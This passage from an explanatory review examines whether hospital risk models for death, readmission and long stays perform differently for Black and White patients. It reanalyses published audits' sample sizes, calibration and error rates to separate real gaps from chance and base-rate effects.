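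A shortage of Black patients in the training data is not a complete explanation either. The Boston data included 2,016 stays by Black patients, compared with 679 by Hispanic patients and 492 by Asian patients. Yet when the model was applied at Stanford, it ranked risk slightly more accurately among Hispanic and Asian patients than among White patients.

The small number of deaths is a more serious problem. Only 354 of the Stanford stays were by Black patients. At a death rate of 9.3%, that is about 33 deaths, which gives the AUROC a margin of error of roughly ±0.09. The Boston test probably included about 30 such deaths.

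The retrained model was tested on far fewer deaths among Black patients. The width of the published confidence intervals implies a test set of about 950 stays, or 15% of the Stanford data. About 55 of those stays would have been by Black patients, and at their death rate of 7.3%, about four would have ended in death. With four deaths, the AUROC is the average of the shares of survivors who scored lower than each patient who died. If all four patients outscored 90% of the survivors, the AUROC would be 0.90, but it would fall to 0.73 if one of them outscored only 20% and the other three stayed the same.

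Röösli and colleagues consider their results statistically sound, and the gap ran in the same direction at two hospitals, which is some evidence that it is real. But the second and third stages both used Stanford patients, so the finding comes from two independent groups of patients, not three. The researchers also found worse predictions for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in the first and third stages. They analysed race and insurance separately, so one gap could account for part of the other.

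In Boston the model predicted that 10.4% of patients would die, and 11.6% did. At Stanford it understated risk by more, predicting 7.0% when 10.2% died. Retraining helped only slightly, and the model still understated risk in every group, though least for Black patients. It therefore had the best average calibration for Black patients, even though it was worst at ranking them by risk.

Chance could easily have produced that result too. With one more death among the 55 or so stays by Black patients, the death rate would have been about 9% instead of 7.3%, and the model would have understated their risk by nearly two percentage points more.

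The model's developers labelled patients high risk if their predicted chance of death was above 50%. The model would have been of doubtful use to anyone at that cut-off, because it identified about a quarter of the patients who died in Boston and fewer than a fifth of those who died at Stanford.

### Models moved from hospital to hospital

Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess are both wealthy teaching hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied a wider range of hospitals in the eICU database. They took the ten with the most intensive-care stays, trained a model at each and tested it at the others. Each model was a logistic regression on 14 variables from the first day in intensive care, taken from an older severity score called SAPS II. They repeated the training and testing with 100 random samples of 1,631 stays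 per hospital.

They combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one minority group and compared it with everyone else. They set the cut-off at the death rate of the hospital where they were testing the model. The two groups' false negative rates (the share of deaths the model missed) differed by a median of 9.3 percentage points, and by more than 16.8 points in a quarter of the tests. Some models missed a larger share of deaths among minority patients, and others missed a larger share among the rest.

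These are absolute differences, which ignore direction, and they are almost never zero even when a model works equally well for both groups. If a sample of 1,631 stays included 100 deaths, 15 of them among minority patients, and the model's true FNR were 30% in both groups, chance alone would produce a median difference of nearly 9 points. Some hospitals had even smaller numbers. One had data on only 74 stays by minority patients, and its results were very different from those of the other nine.

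Singh and colleagues then pooled the hospitals into four US regions, trained a model in each and tested it in the others, with 5,000 stays per region. Overall performance became more consistent. The median calibration slope rose from 0.85 to 0.97, and the AUROC hardly varied between regions. The median difference in FNR fell to 4.0 points.

The researchers conclude that pooling did not remove the disparities, and the figures do still show them. But chance differences shrink with the square root of the sample size, so tripling the sample would have cut a purely random gap of 9.3 points to about 5.3. The observed gap fell further than that, so much of the original gap could have been noise.

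Two of the regional results suggest a disadvantage for minority patients. When models from the Midwest and the Northeast were tested in the West, they missed 6.4 and 8.1 percentage points more of the deaths among minority patients than among other patients. Both 95% intervals include zero (the first runs from −7.7 to 17.4). Singh and colleagues also report a very small p-value for these differences, but its calculation appears to treat the 100 random samples as independent, although all came from the same patients.

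Whatever the size of the gaps, a model that had a good overall AUROC and calibration slope at a hospital did not reliably perform similarly for the two groups there. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere therefore cannot infer from good overall performance that the model works equally well for both groups.

### Audits that found little difference

Some results from the same database are reassuring. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, describe GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that builds a point score from data. The score looks like a traditional severity score, but the algorithm chooses the variables, ranges and points. The researchers trained it on about 30,000 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on eICU, so both the hospitals and the patients were new. Black patients made up 11% of the test set, which had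 on the order of 100,000 patients.

Their score with 40 variables had an AUROC of 0.859 for both Black and White patients. Scores with 10 and 15 variables ranked Black patients slightly less well, by 0.008 in each case. The more interesting comparison is of predicted with actual deaths, because the researchers calculated it for the older scores on the same patients:

| Score | SMR, Black | SMR, White | Black ÷ White |
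|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| OASIS | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GroupFasterRisk, 10 variables | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| GroupFasterRisk, 15 variables | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| GroupFasterRisk, 40 variables | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

All three new scores came much closer to the actual number of deaths than APACHE IVa did. The 10-variable score still overstated Black patients' risk relative to White patients' by almost as much as APACHE IVa, but this gap nearly disappeared with 40 variables. Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these ratios. With perhaps 1,000 deaths among Black patients, each SMR for that group could be off by about 6% in either direction, so the trend from 10 to 40 variables may be due to chance.

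The much older OASIS had a ratio of 0.96 on these patients, so the narrow gap can't be credited to machine learning either. OASIS had a far wider gap in the Boston data that Sarkar and colleagues used, so the same score can evidently perform quite differently for two groups in one hospital and almost equally across two hundred.

Van Schaik, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft and Philips tested a model that compares intensive-care units by their expected and actual deaths (*Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, presented at a workshop in 2021 and posted online in 2024). The model also used eICU data and did not have race as an input. Its AUROC was 0.928 for Black, 0.922 for White, 0.928 for Hispanic, 0.923 for Asian and 0.934 for Native American patients.

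Differences by diagnosis were more than ten times as large as differences by race. The AUROC was 0.96 for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that usually responds well to insulin, and 0.82 for patients admitted after a cardiac arrest.

### Results since 2025, and commercial products

Newer work on the Boston hospital does not reproduce the gap that Röösli and colleagues found there. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025) describes ETHOS, a model with the same general design as the language models behind chatbots. It treats a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as admissions, diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and learns to continue the sequence. Unlike the models above, it covers hospital patients in general, not just those in intensive care. The researchers tested it on MIMIC-IV alongside a more conventional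 model called MEDS-Tab:

| Predicting death in hospital | ETHOS, AUROC (95% interval) | MEDS-Tab, AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.959 (0.954–0.970) | 0.918 (0.892–0.948) |
| White | 0.920 (0.909–0.925) | 0.871 (0.868–0.878) |
| Hispanic | 0.942 (0.933–0.981) | 0.890 (0.846–0.954) |
| Asian | 0.953 (0.947–0.965) | 0.895 (0.825–0.909) |
| Race unknown | 0.890 (0.875–0.910) | 0.789 (0.779–0.824) |

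Both models ranked risk of death more accurately among Black patients than among White patients. This result calls for some of the same caution as the opposite one, because the number of deaths among Black patients was again small. The test set included 2,321 Black patients, and only 1.85% of cases overall ended in death. Both models did worst for patients of unknown race, who were 43% of the total. If many of them were Black, the comparison between Black and White patients could look different.

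Another model tested on MIMIC-IV used data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death within 30 days. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 across racial groups, against 0.90 overall. Calibration was less even, with average predicted risk and the actual death rate differing by 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The researchers said the model should be recalibrated for both groups before any use.

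If the gap is predicted minus observed risk, as is usual, the model overstated risk for Black patients and understated it for the others. That would fit the results for SOFA-2 at the same hospital, where patients of unknown race died far more often than expected from their scores. The comparison was exploratory and did not correct for the number of groups examined.

*Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* tested a model of death among extremely preterm infants and found a similar error. The model overestimated the risk for babies of Black mothers. Its AUROC was also lower for these babies, at 0.713 against 0.746 for all infants, but the 95% interval of 0.655 to 0.770 includes the overall figure. The mother's ethnicity was missing for 26% of the infants.

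Most hospitals don't use research models like these and are more likely to run a commercial early-warning score, which updates through the day and alerts staff when a patient on an ordinary ward seems to be getting worse. These products predict deterioration, a broader outcome than death. According to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only two general early-warning scores as of 2024, the Rothman Index and eCARTv5.

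*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports the model's performance by race in 1.77 million hospital encounters, 252,982 of them involving Black patients. The AUROC was 0.831 for Black patients and 0.834 for all patients. Two simpler scores that do not use machine learning, the National and the Modified Early Warning Score, were less accurate, but the gap was just as small, with each AUROC 0.003 higher for Black patients than for all patients. eCARTv5's AUROC was lowest for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 0.814 in 6,468 encounters.

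Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, has a competing product called the Deterioration Index. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an AUROC of 0.79 for it across 542,983 encounters, but that figure combines patients of all races.

### Equal ranking with unequal errors

An audit from the University of Pennsylvania is the clearest case of a model that ranks patients equally well across groups but makes unequal errors. The model predicts death within six months of admission, in hospital or afterwards, so its outcome is not comparable with the others. It is meant to prompt a consultation about palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients plan their treatment. In *Evaluating equity in performance*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) applied the model to 58,464 admissions to three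 urban hospitals in 2017.

AUROC and calibration did not differ consistently by race. But the false-negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for non-Hispanic White patients (95% interval 2.3 to 7.8), and the false-positive rate was 6.0 points lower. The model was thus more likely to miss Black patients who would die within six months than White patients who would. Its accuracy, the share of all patients labelled correctly, was nevertheless 5.1 points higher for Black patients. An auditor who reported only accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group was at a disadvantage.

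Teeple and colleagues suggest age as a possible reason. Being younger strongly lowered a patient's predicted risk, and the Black patients were younger on average. A correct score produces the same pattern in a group with fewer high-risk patients, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. Still, because of these errors, fewer of the Black patients near the end of life would have received a prompt for palliative care. Results were similar for Hispanic patients, younger patients, patients on Medicaid and those from poorer areas.

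The intensive-care model from Microsoft and Philips showed the opposite pattern of errors. At a 5% cut-off, the FNR was 12.5% for Black patients and 15.0% for White patients, while the FPRs were 17.5% and 16.5%. The published figures imply that about 5.5% of patients died in each group, so differing death rates are an unlikely cause. The model still labelled a slightly larger share of Black patients as high risk (21.3% against 20.3%), which is consistent with it slightly overestimating their risk, as the older severity scores did. However, van Schaik and colleagues don't give group sizes or confidence intervals.

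### Why some studies find gaps and others do not

The studies' results vary more with the number of deaths in their data than with any other factor. Singh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used eICU, so they studied many of the same patients. Singh and colleagues split the data into samples of 1,631 stays and found large gaps in both directions, while Zhu and colleagues kept the data together and found almost no gap in how well the models ranked patients by risk. The models trained on single hospitals also had less data, and their calibration slopes suggest that they partly overfitted their small samples.

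Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied this problem with simulated patients, for whom they knew the true disparities. They point out that a difference in FNR depends on the number of patients who had the outcome, not on the size of the group as a whole. For a conventional test with 80% power, their formula for the smallest detectable difference is approximately

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

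Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.3. With 33 deaths among Black patients at Stanford, the smallest detectable difference is 32 percentage points. The formula assumes that the other group is just as small, and allowing for the roughly 290 deaths among White patients lowers the figure to about 24 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,300 deaths in each group, or about 700 in the smaller group if the other is many times larger. A single hospital's test set is usually too small for that. Of the databases in these audits, eICU is large enough, with about 1,200 deaths among Black patients in the audit by Sarkar and colleagues.

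The simulations also show that simply counting significant results can be misleading. Across 16 simulated prediction tasks, differences by race were larger on average than differences by food security. But they were significant in only 11 tasks, compared with all 16 for food security, because the smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the outcome. Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit of a small group cannot show whether a model has no disparity or the test was too weak to detect one. Because the data are synthetic, the results are about auditing methods and give no evidence on any real group of patients.

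Real data lead to much the same conclusion. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models of hospital death across 158 groups of patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU to see whether the models disagreed about a group, not whether either was unfair to it. Even with 50,650 admissions in the test data, only one group, patients with heart conditions, showed a clear disagreement and had enough patients to support it. The shortage of patients is worse for smaller ethnic groups. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) used an eICU sample with only 42 to 68 deaths in each of its Asian, Hispanic and Native American groups.

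The choice of measure also affects whether an audit finds a gap. The audits that report little difference mostly rely on the AUROC, while Singh and colleagues counted errors at a cut-off. The Penn audit found a gap by one measure and none by the other, in the same model and patients. For models of hospital death, Roy and colleagues would give priority to calibration, because clinicians may use the probability itself when they discuss treatment with a family. They also warn against relying on averages, since the error in the worst-calibrated part of the risk range was about five times the average error in their simulations.

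The evidence is less reassuring by that standard than by AUROC. GroupFasterRisk with 10 variables, the 30-day model and the model for preterm infants all appear to overstate risk for Black patients, at least relative to other patients. The retrained Stanford model fits this pattern too, because it understated risk for everyone but least for Black patients. Each result is uncertain, but all are in the same direction as the results of the much larger studies of severity scores.

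Finally, the patients differ between studies, partly because hospitals differ in whom they admit to intensive care. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimates that in MIMIC data, patients were admitted to intensive care when their risk of death reached 3.9% if they were Black and 4.7% if they were White. Among those admitted, 9.7% of Black patients and 12.1% of White patients died. The Black and White patients used to test an intensive-care model on these data therefore differ in how ill they are, and both groups would be different at a hospital with another admission policy.

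## Do readmission models make different errors for Black and White patients?

Readmission models do make different errors for Black and White patients, but mostly because Black patients return to hospital more often, so the difference need not be a fault in the models. At a fixed cut-off, the common readmission scores miss a larger share of White patients' readmissions and wrongly label a larger share of Black patients high risk. They rank patients about equally well in both groups. But among patients labelled high risk, Black patients tend to return more often than White patients, so the scores probably understate Black patients' risk by comparison. Models that predict death in intensive care usually made the opposite error, overstating Black patients' risk compared with White patients'.

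### Three scores in Maryland and Florida

In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) found no validation study of LACE or HOSPITAL that compared Black with White patients, although LACE dates from 2010. Wang and colleagues published such a comparison in 2024, using nearly every hospital discharge in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. Black patients accounted for 34% of the 1.9 million discharges in Maryland and 17% of the 8.7 million in Florida. The databases link each patient's stays at different hospitals within a state, so a readmission to another hospital in the same state still counts.

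Black patients were younger than White patients, by an average of seven years in Maryland and twelve in Florida, but they had more chronic illness and longer hospital stays. Their rate of unplanned readmission was also higher, at 12.8% versus 11.1% for White patients in Maryland and 17.1% versus 13.9% in Florida.

The researchers applied LACE and HOSPITAL to all of these discharges. They applied the CMS formula only to general medical patients, first with its published weights and then with weights refitted to each state's data:

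| Model and state | AUROC, White / Black | FNR, White / Black | FPR, White / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| LACE, Florida | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| CMS as published, Maryland | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.54 |
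| CMS as published, Florida | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.47 |
| CMS refitted, Maryland | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.35 |
| CMS refitted, Florida | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.38 |

No model ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients, and several ranked them more accurately. The error rates differed in the same direction every time. The widest gap was for the published CMS formula in Florida, which missed 47% of White patients' readmissions and 28% of Black patients'. It also gave a false alarm for 47% of the Black patients who did not return, compared with 34% of the White patients. Chance can't explain gaps of this size in so much data. (The paper gives p = 0.41 for the nine-point gap in FNR for LACE in Maryland, but with more than 190,000 readmissions behind the comparison, that p-value is almost certainly a mistake.)

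None of these models is very good at identifying patients who will return. LACE and HOSPITAL missed between 59% and 75% of readmissions, depending on the group. The CMS formula missed fewer only because its cut-off was so low. Judging by the published error rates, it labelled about half of Black medical patients and 37% of White medical patients in Florida as high risk, far more than most hospitals could visit at home. Newer models can do better. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, from 2026, describes a model with an AUROC of 0.78 in 267,491 discharges not used to develop it.

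### How much of the gap comes from the readmission rates

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that the models missed more readmissions among White patients, who were less ill on average. They suggest that White patients may go to hospital more readily when their risk is low, while Black patients may put off care or go without it. If so, some Black patients counted as false positives needed hospital care but did not get it. This explanation may well be right, but the error rates would differ even if it were wrong.

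Groups A and B in the earlier example showed that even a perfectly calibrated score has a lower FNR and a higher FPR in the group that is readmitted more often. But the readmission rates of A and B were further apart than those of Black and White patients in Maryland, and it isn't obvious that a gap between 11% and 13% would affect the error rates much.

A rough calculation suggests that it does. Assume that risk follows a bell curve within each group on the log-odds scale, and that the score is perfectly calibrated and ranks both groups equally well. Then take the error rates for White patients as given, and change nothing except the readmission rate:

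| Score and state | FNR, Black: expected from readmission rates alone | FNR, Black: actual | FPR, Black: expected | FPR, Black: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| LACE, Florida | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

For LACE in Maryland, the difference in readmission rates accounts for nearly the whole gap. In the other three cases it would have produced a wider gap than the one the researchers found. (The same check is not possible for the CMS formula, because the paper gives no readmission rates by race for medical patients alone.)

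The effect is this large because the scores separate patients poorly. A score with an AUROC of 0.68 gives most patients fairly similar risks, so a small rise in a group's average risk moves many patients over the cut-off. If LACE had an AUROC of 0.85 and missed the same share of White patients' readmissions in Florida, the difference in readmission rates would produce an FNR gap of about 6 percentage points instead of 14.

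Three other results fit this explanation. First, in the same audit, patients from the poorest quarter of postcodes returned more often than other patients, and every model had a lower FNR and a higher FPR for them.

The gaps also varied between hospitals and shrank towards zero where more of the patients were Black. In Maryland, the decline was clearest in hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals of that kind, the gaps for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed. Wang and colleagues add that Black and White patients had similar readmission rates in Maryland hospitals with more than 70% Black patients. Equal readmission rates should give roughly equal error rates, and they did. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean these hospitals gave better care, since both groups were readmitted more often than average.

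The base rates are reversed in emergency departments, where *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) tested models that predict which patients will be admitted. Its accuracy figures imply that hospitals admitted about 44% of White patients and 28% of Black patients. With race left out of the model, the FNR was 46% for Black and 35% for White patients, and the FPR was 11% for Black and 17% for White patients. The model therefore missed a larger share of the Black patients who were admitted, although its calibration was generally good in every racial group. An auditor who measured bias by error rates would conclude that emergency models are biased against Black patients and readmission models against White patients.

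*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) notes that two reasonable demands conflict when outcome rates differ between groups. The first is calibration, which means that patients with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. The second is that patients with the same outcome get similar scores, whatever their group, which would make the error rates equal. Only a model that predicts perfectly can meet both demands, so developers can't equalize error rates by improving calibration.

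### Does a high score mean the same thing for both groups?

If error rates are a poor guide, it is better to ask whether Black and White patients with the same score are readmitted equally often. Wang and colleagues looked at calibration, which bears on this question, but their figures do not support their claim that it was better for White patients.

Part of the evidence is the Brier score, but the published figures are almost certainly misclassification rates, as noted earlier. Arithmetic confirms this for the CMS formula, because a Brier score cannot exceed the sum of the average predicted risk and the actual outcome rate. In Maryland, the published formula's average prediction was 10.5% and its reported Brier score was 0.44, which would be possible only if at least a third of the patients returned within 30 days.

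The other evidence is the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and compares predicted with actual readmissions in each group. A small p-value means the two don't match. Every p-value in the audit was below 0.001, which the paper misreads as "excellent goodness of fit". But these p-values aren't strong evidence of bad calibration either, because with hundreds of thousands of patients, even an error too small to matter will produce a tiny p-value.

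The paper also concludes that the published CMS formula underestimated readmissions and the refitted one overestimated them, but it compares predictions for medical patients with the readmission rate among all patients, including surgical ones. Refitting a logistic regression makes its average prediction equal the actual rate in the data used for fitting. The refitted formula's average prediction of 14.7% in Maryland is therefore probably close to the true rate for medical patients, who are readmitted more often than the 11.3% average for all patients.

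Still, the published figures do allow a cruder check. For LACE and HOSPITAL, the paper gives the share of each group labelled high risk, the share who returned and the FNR. Together these imply how many of the patients with each label returned:

| Score and state | Returned, of those labelled high risk: White / Black | Returned, of those labelled low risk: White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 24% / 25% | 9.2% / 9.9% |
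| LACE, Florida | 27% / 32% | 11.6% / 13.1% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 24% / 28% | 9.4% / 10.3% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 29% / 38% | 11.5% / 12.4% |

Black patients returned more often than White patients with the same label in all eight comparisons. Even a correct score would produce some difference, because a group at higher risk tends to have more patients well above the cut-off, but the difference should be small. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, about 29% of the Black patients whom HOSPITAL labelled high risk in Florida would have returned, but 38% did.

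HOSPITAL seems to understate Black patients' risk relative to White patients', at least in Florida and in the version without laboratory values. LACE shows little sign of this error in Maryland. Wang and colleagues rated HOSPITAL the least racially biased model in Florida by most of their measures, largely because its false positive rates for Black and White patients were so similar. That similarity may result from understating Black patients' risk, since a score that fully reflected their higher risk would have labelled more of them high risk and had a higher false positive rate for them.

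*Implementation Experience with a 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk Score* (Misra-Hebert, Felix and colleagues, 2022) found the same kind of error in a score that the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals have shown staff since 2017. The score comes from a logistic regression on 18 variables, including past admissions, laboratory results, insurance and whether a language barrier, poor health literacy or impaired cognition might make it hard for a patient to follow advice. A score of 40 or more out of 100 brings up a red banner and is one of the criteria for offering extra support after discharge. The study covered 600,872 discharges from eleven hospitals in Ohio and Florida between 2017 and 2020.

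The AUROC was 0.69 overall and above 0.65 in every racial and ethnic category. By the published counts, which include only returns to the Clinic's own hospitals, 19.0% of Black patients' discharges and 15.5% of White patients' were followed by a readmission. At high scores, the model overpredicted readmission for White patients compared with Black patients, so a White patient with a red banner was less likely to return than a Black patient with the same score. Some White patients may therefore have qualified for support ahead of Black patients at greater risk.

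Misra-Hebert and colleagues think the harm is limited, since doctors and nurses can refer patients to these programmes whatever their score. That seems reasonable, particularly as the banner's cut-off of 40 identified only 16% of the patients who were readmitted in data from 2016, before the score went into use.

Neither audit shows why Black patients return more often than their scores predict. The scores depend mainly on illness and past hospital use, and leave out much of what affects patients after they go home, including neighbourhood conditions.

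### The Stanford model and the 45 patients behind its result

One readmission model ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients. Pfohl and colleagues trained a neural network on Stanford admissions, mainly to study the effects of forcing such models to treat groups alike. Before any adjustment, its AUROC for readmission was 0.66 for Black patients, the lowest of any group, and 0.71 for White patients.

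The tenth of patients that the researchers held back for testing would have included about 781 Black patients, and at a readmission rate of 5.8%, about 45 of them returned. A standard formula, due to Hanley and McNeil, gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ the number without it. Q₁ stands for A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ for 2A² ÷ (1 + A). With A = 0.66, n₁ = 45 and n₀ = 736, the standard error is 0.045. The same calculation for each group gives these intervals:

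| Group | AUROC | Readmitted patients in the test (estimated) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.66 | 45 | 0.57–0.75 |
| White | 0.71 | 524 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 184 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Asian | 0.78 | 158 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Other | 0.80 | 90 | 0.74–0.86 |

The interval for Black patients contains the entire interval for White patients. The two groups differ by 0.05, plus or minus 0.09, so the model might rank Black patients much less accurately than White patients or slightly more accurately.

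The paper's margin around each AUROC shows how much the results varied when Pfohl and colleagues trained the model ten times on different parts of the data. They tested all ten versions on the same patients, so the margin doesn't reflect how much the AUROC depends on which patients were in the test set. If those 45 patients happened to be unusually hard to predict, every version would have done badly on them and the margin would still have been narrow.

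The model's calibration errors were small. On average, it overstated risk by 0.7 percentage points for Black patients and 0.2 points for White patients. The 0.7-point error is about an eighth of the Black patients' actual risk, which would be worth correcting if it were real. But a readmission rate measured in 781 people is uncertain by about 1.6 points in either direction, so the error may be due to chance and doesn't seriously challenge the opposite pattern in Ohio and Florida.

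The Stanford gap could still be real. The neural network was trained on more than half a million features but roughly 400 readmissions of Black patients, and it might fit a small group less well than a short score designed by hand would. The audit in Maryland and Florida tested no models of that kind. Checking whether the gap is real would take a much larger test set.

Chance is a less likely explanation for two other gaps at Stanford, where the model ranked White patients less accurately than Asian patients (by 0.07) and Hispanic patients (by 0.06). In 2023, Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha reported the same pattern in New York in *Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness*, using models trained and tested on nearly two million hospital stays from 2016. The AUROC was 0.68 for White patients, 0.72 for Hispanic patients, 0.73 for Native American patients and 0.74 for Asian patients.

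Shih and colleagues also found that Black patients had 30% higher odds of readmission than other patients after adjusting for other characteristics. They conclude that the models passed on existing disparities without adding to them. That conclusion is hard to assess because most of the models were poorly calibrated. One of the two exceptions gave no patient in the test data a risk above 40%.

### Psychiatric patients, and two audits that measured overall error

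Some audits report only an overall error rate, the share of all patients whom the model labelled wrongly. An early example is *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019). It predicted readmission within 30 days from the notes of 3,202 psychiatric inpatients at a New England hospital between 2011 and 2015, using logistic regression on the 5,000 most common words.

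The model's error rate was highest for Black patients, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant. The researchers had only 4,214 notes and tested the model on a fifth of them in each round, so they could easily have missed a real difference, as with the Stanford model.

The only significant difference in the psychiatric data was by insurance, with more errors for privately insured patients. Chen and colleagues used the same method to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, and the model made more errors for patients with public insurance and for women. The same group had earlier found differences by race in those data.

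Base rates may explain the reversal by insurance. Privately insured patients had the higher rate of psychiatric readmission, and publicly insured patients had the higher death rate in intensive care. In each setting, the group with more outcomes had more errors. This is expected when a model gives most patients a low risk, because its errors are then mainly for patients who have the outcome. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that notes predict better for patients who use a service regularly, and they name the publicly insured in intensive care and the privately insured in psychiatry. However, their models did worst for those two groups.

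In Maryland and Florida, the overall error rate was 1 to 8 percentage points higher for Black patients under every model. Wang and colleagues count this as a form of bias, but here too, a higher readmission rate among Black patients could produce much of the difference.

Raza (2023), in *Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database*, gives error rates by race for patients in MIMIC-III. The false negative rate was 12% for White patients and 2% for Black patients, and the false positive rate was 35% and 27%. These figures deserve little weight. Half of the patients in the study's data had been readmitted, but the rates published for White patients, who made up 69% of the total, are possible only if a few per cent of White patients had been readmitted. The false positive rate is also higher for Black patients in the paper's text but lower in its table.

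### Readmission after surgery

Models for surgical patients are a useful comparison because they often draw on national registries instead of one hospital's records. Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, used the American College of Surgeons' registry to study 112,077 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2012 and 2020. About 9% were Black, 67% were White, and 18% had no race recorded.

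The study trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and found significant differences between racial groups in AUROC, FNR and FPR for all four. Black patients had a higher FPR than White patients in some of the models, as in Maryland and Florida. The group recorded as "other" race stood out most, with the lowest FPR in every model and a higher FNR than Black patients in all but one. We would expect this pattern if the models usually labeled patients in that group low risk.

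Lucas and colleagues also applied the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under this rule, an employer may have to defend its hiring practices if it hires people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. For a risk model, the rule compares the share of each group that gets a favourable prediction. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, points out that the models passed this test for Black compared with White patients. They failed only for the "other" group, which made up less than 6% of patients and may have included people whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly.

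The rule is a poor fit for readmission, whatever its result, because if one group truly returns to the hospital more often, a correct model should label more of its members high risk. Wang and colleagues rejected a similar test for this reason. As Ahmed also notes, the colorectal audit measured ranking and error rates but not calibration, so it can't show whether the models misjudged anyone's risk.

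The most informative surgical audit is more recent. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations between 2013 and 2023 in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It did not have race as an input. They trained it on operations from 2013 and first tested it on about 34,000 others from the same year:

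| Measure for readmission within 30 days | Black minus White | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.011 | −0.012 to 0.032 |
| Observed ÷ predicted readmissions | −0.003 | −0.078 to 0.079 |
| Share of readmissions identified | +0.020 | −0.024 to 0.061 |
| Share of other patients correctly labelled low risk | −0.008 | −0.022 to 0.006 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero. The intervals are narrow enough to make it unlikely that this model ranked Black patients less accurately by anything close to the 0.05 seen at Stanford. But they don't rule out a modest difference in the share of readmissions missed, or an error of several per cent in average predicted risk.

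These patients differ from those in the other audits. About 91% of the operations were on men, and about 60% were outpatient. Veterans also share one health system, which may remove some of the differences in access to care found elsewhere.

Davis and colleagues tested the model every three months until 2023, mainly to see how the initial gaps changed. Some of the gaps across the outcomes they studied did change, and so did the populations. Black patients had higher readmission rates than White patients, particularly between 2016 and 2020, which is enough to produce gaps in error rates. A hospital that found no racial gap when it installed a model could therefore find one a few years later, even if nobody had changed the model.

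## Do predictions of a long hospital stay differ by race?

There is much less evidence on long stays than on death or readmission, but it does not point to a large racial gap. The most informative figures come from Stanford, where a model ranked Black and White patients about equally well by their chance of staying a week or more. The other audits are small or cover a narrow group of patients. The best-known problem with a length-of-stay model, at the University of Chicago, arose from how the hospital planned to use the predictions rather than from inaccurate predictions.

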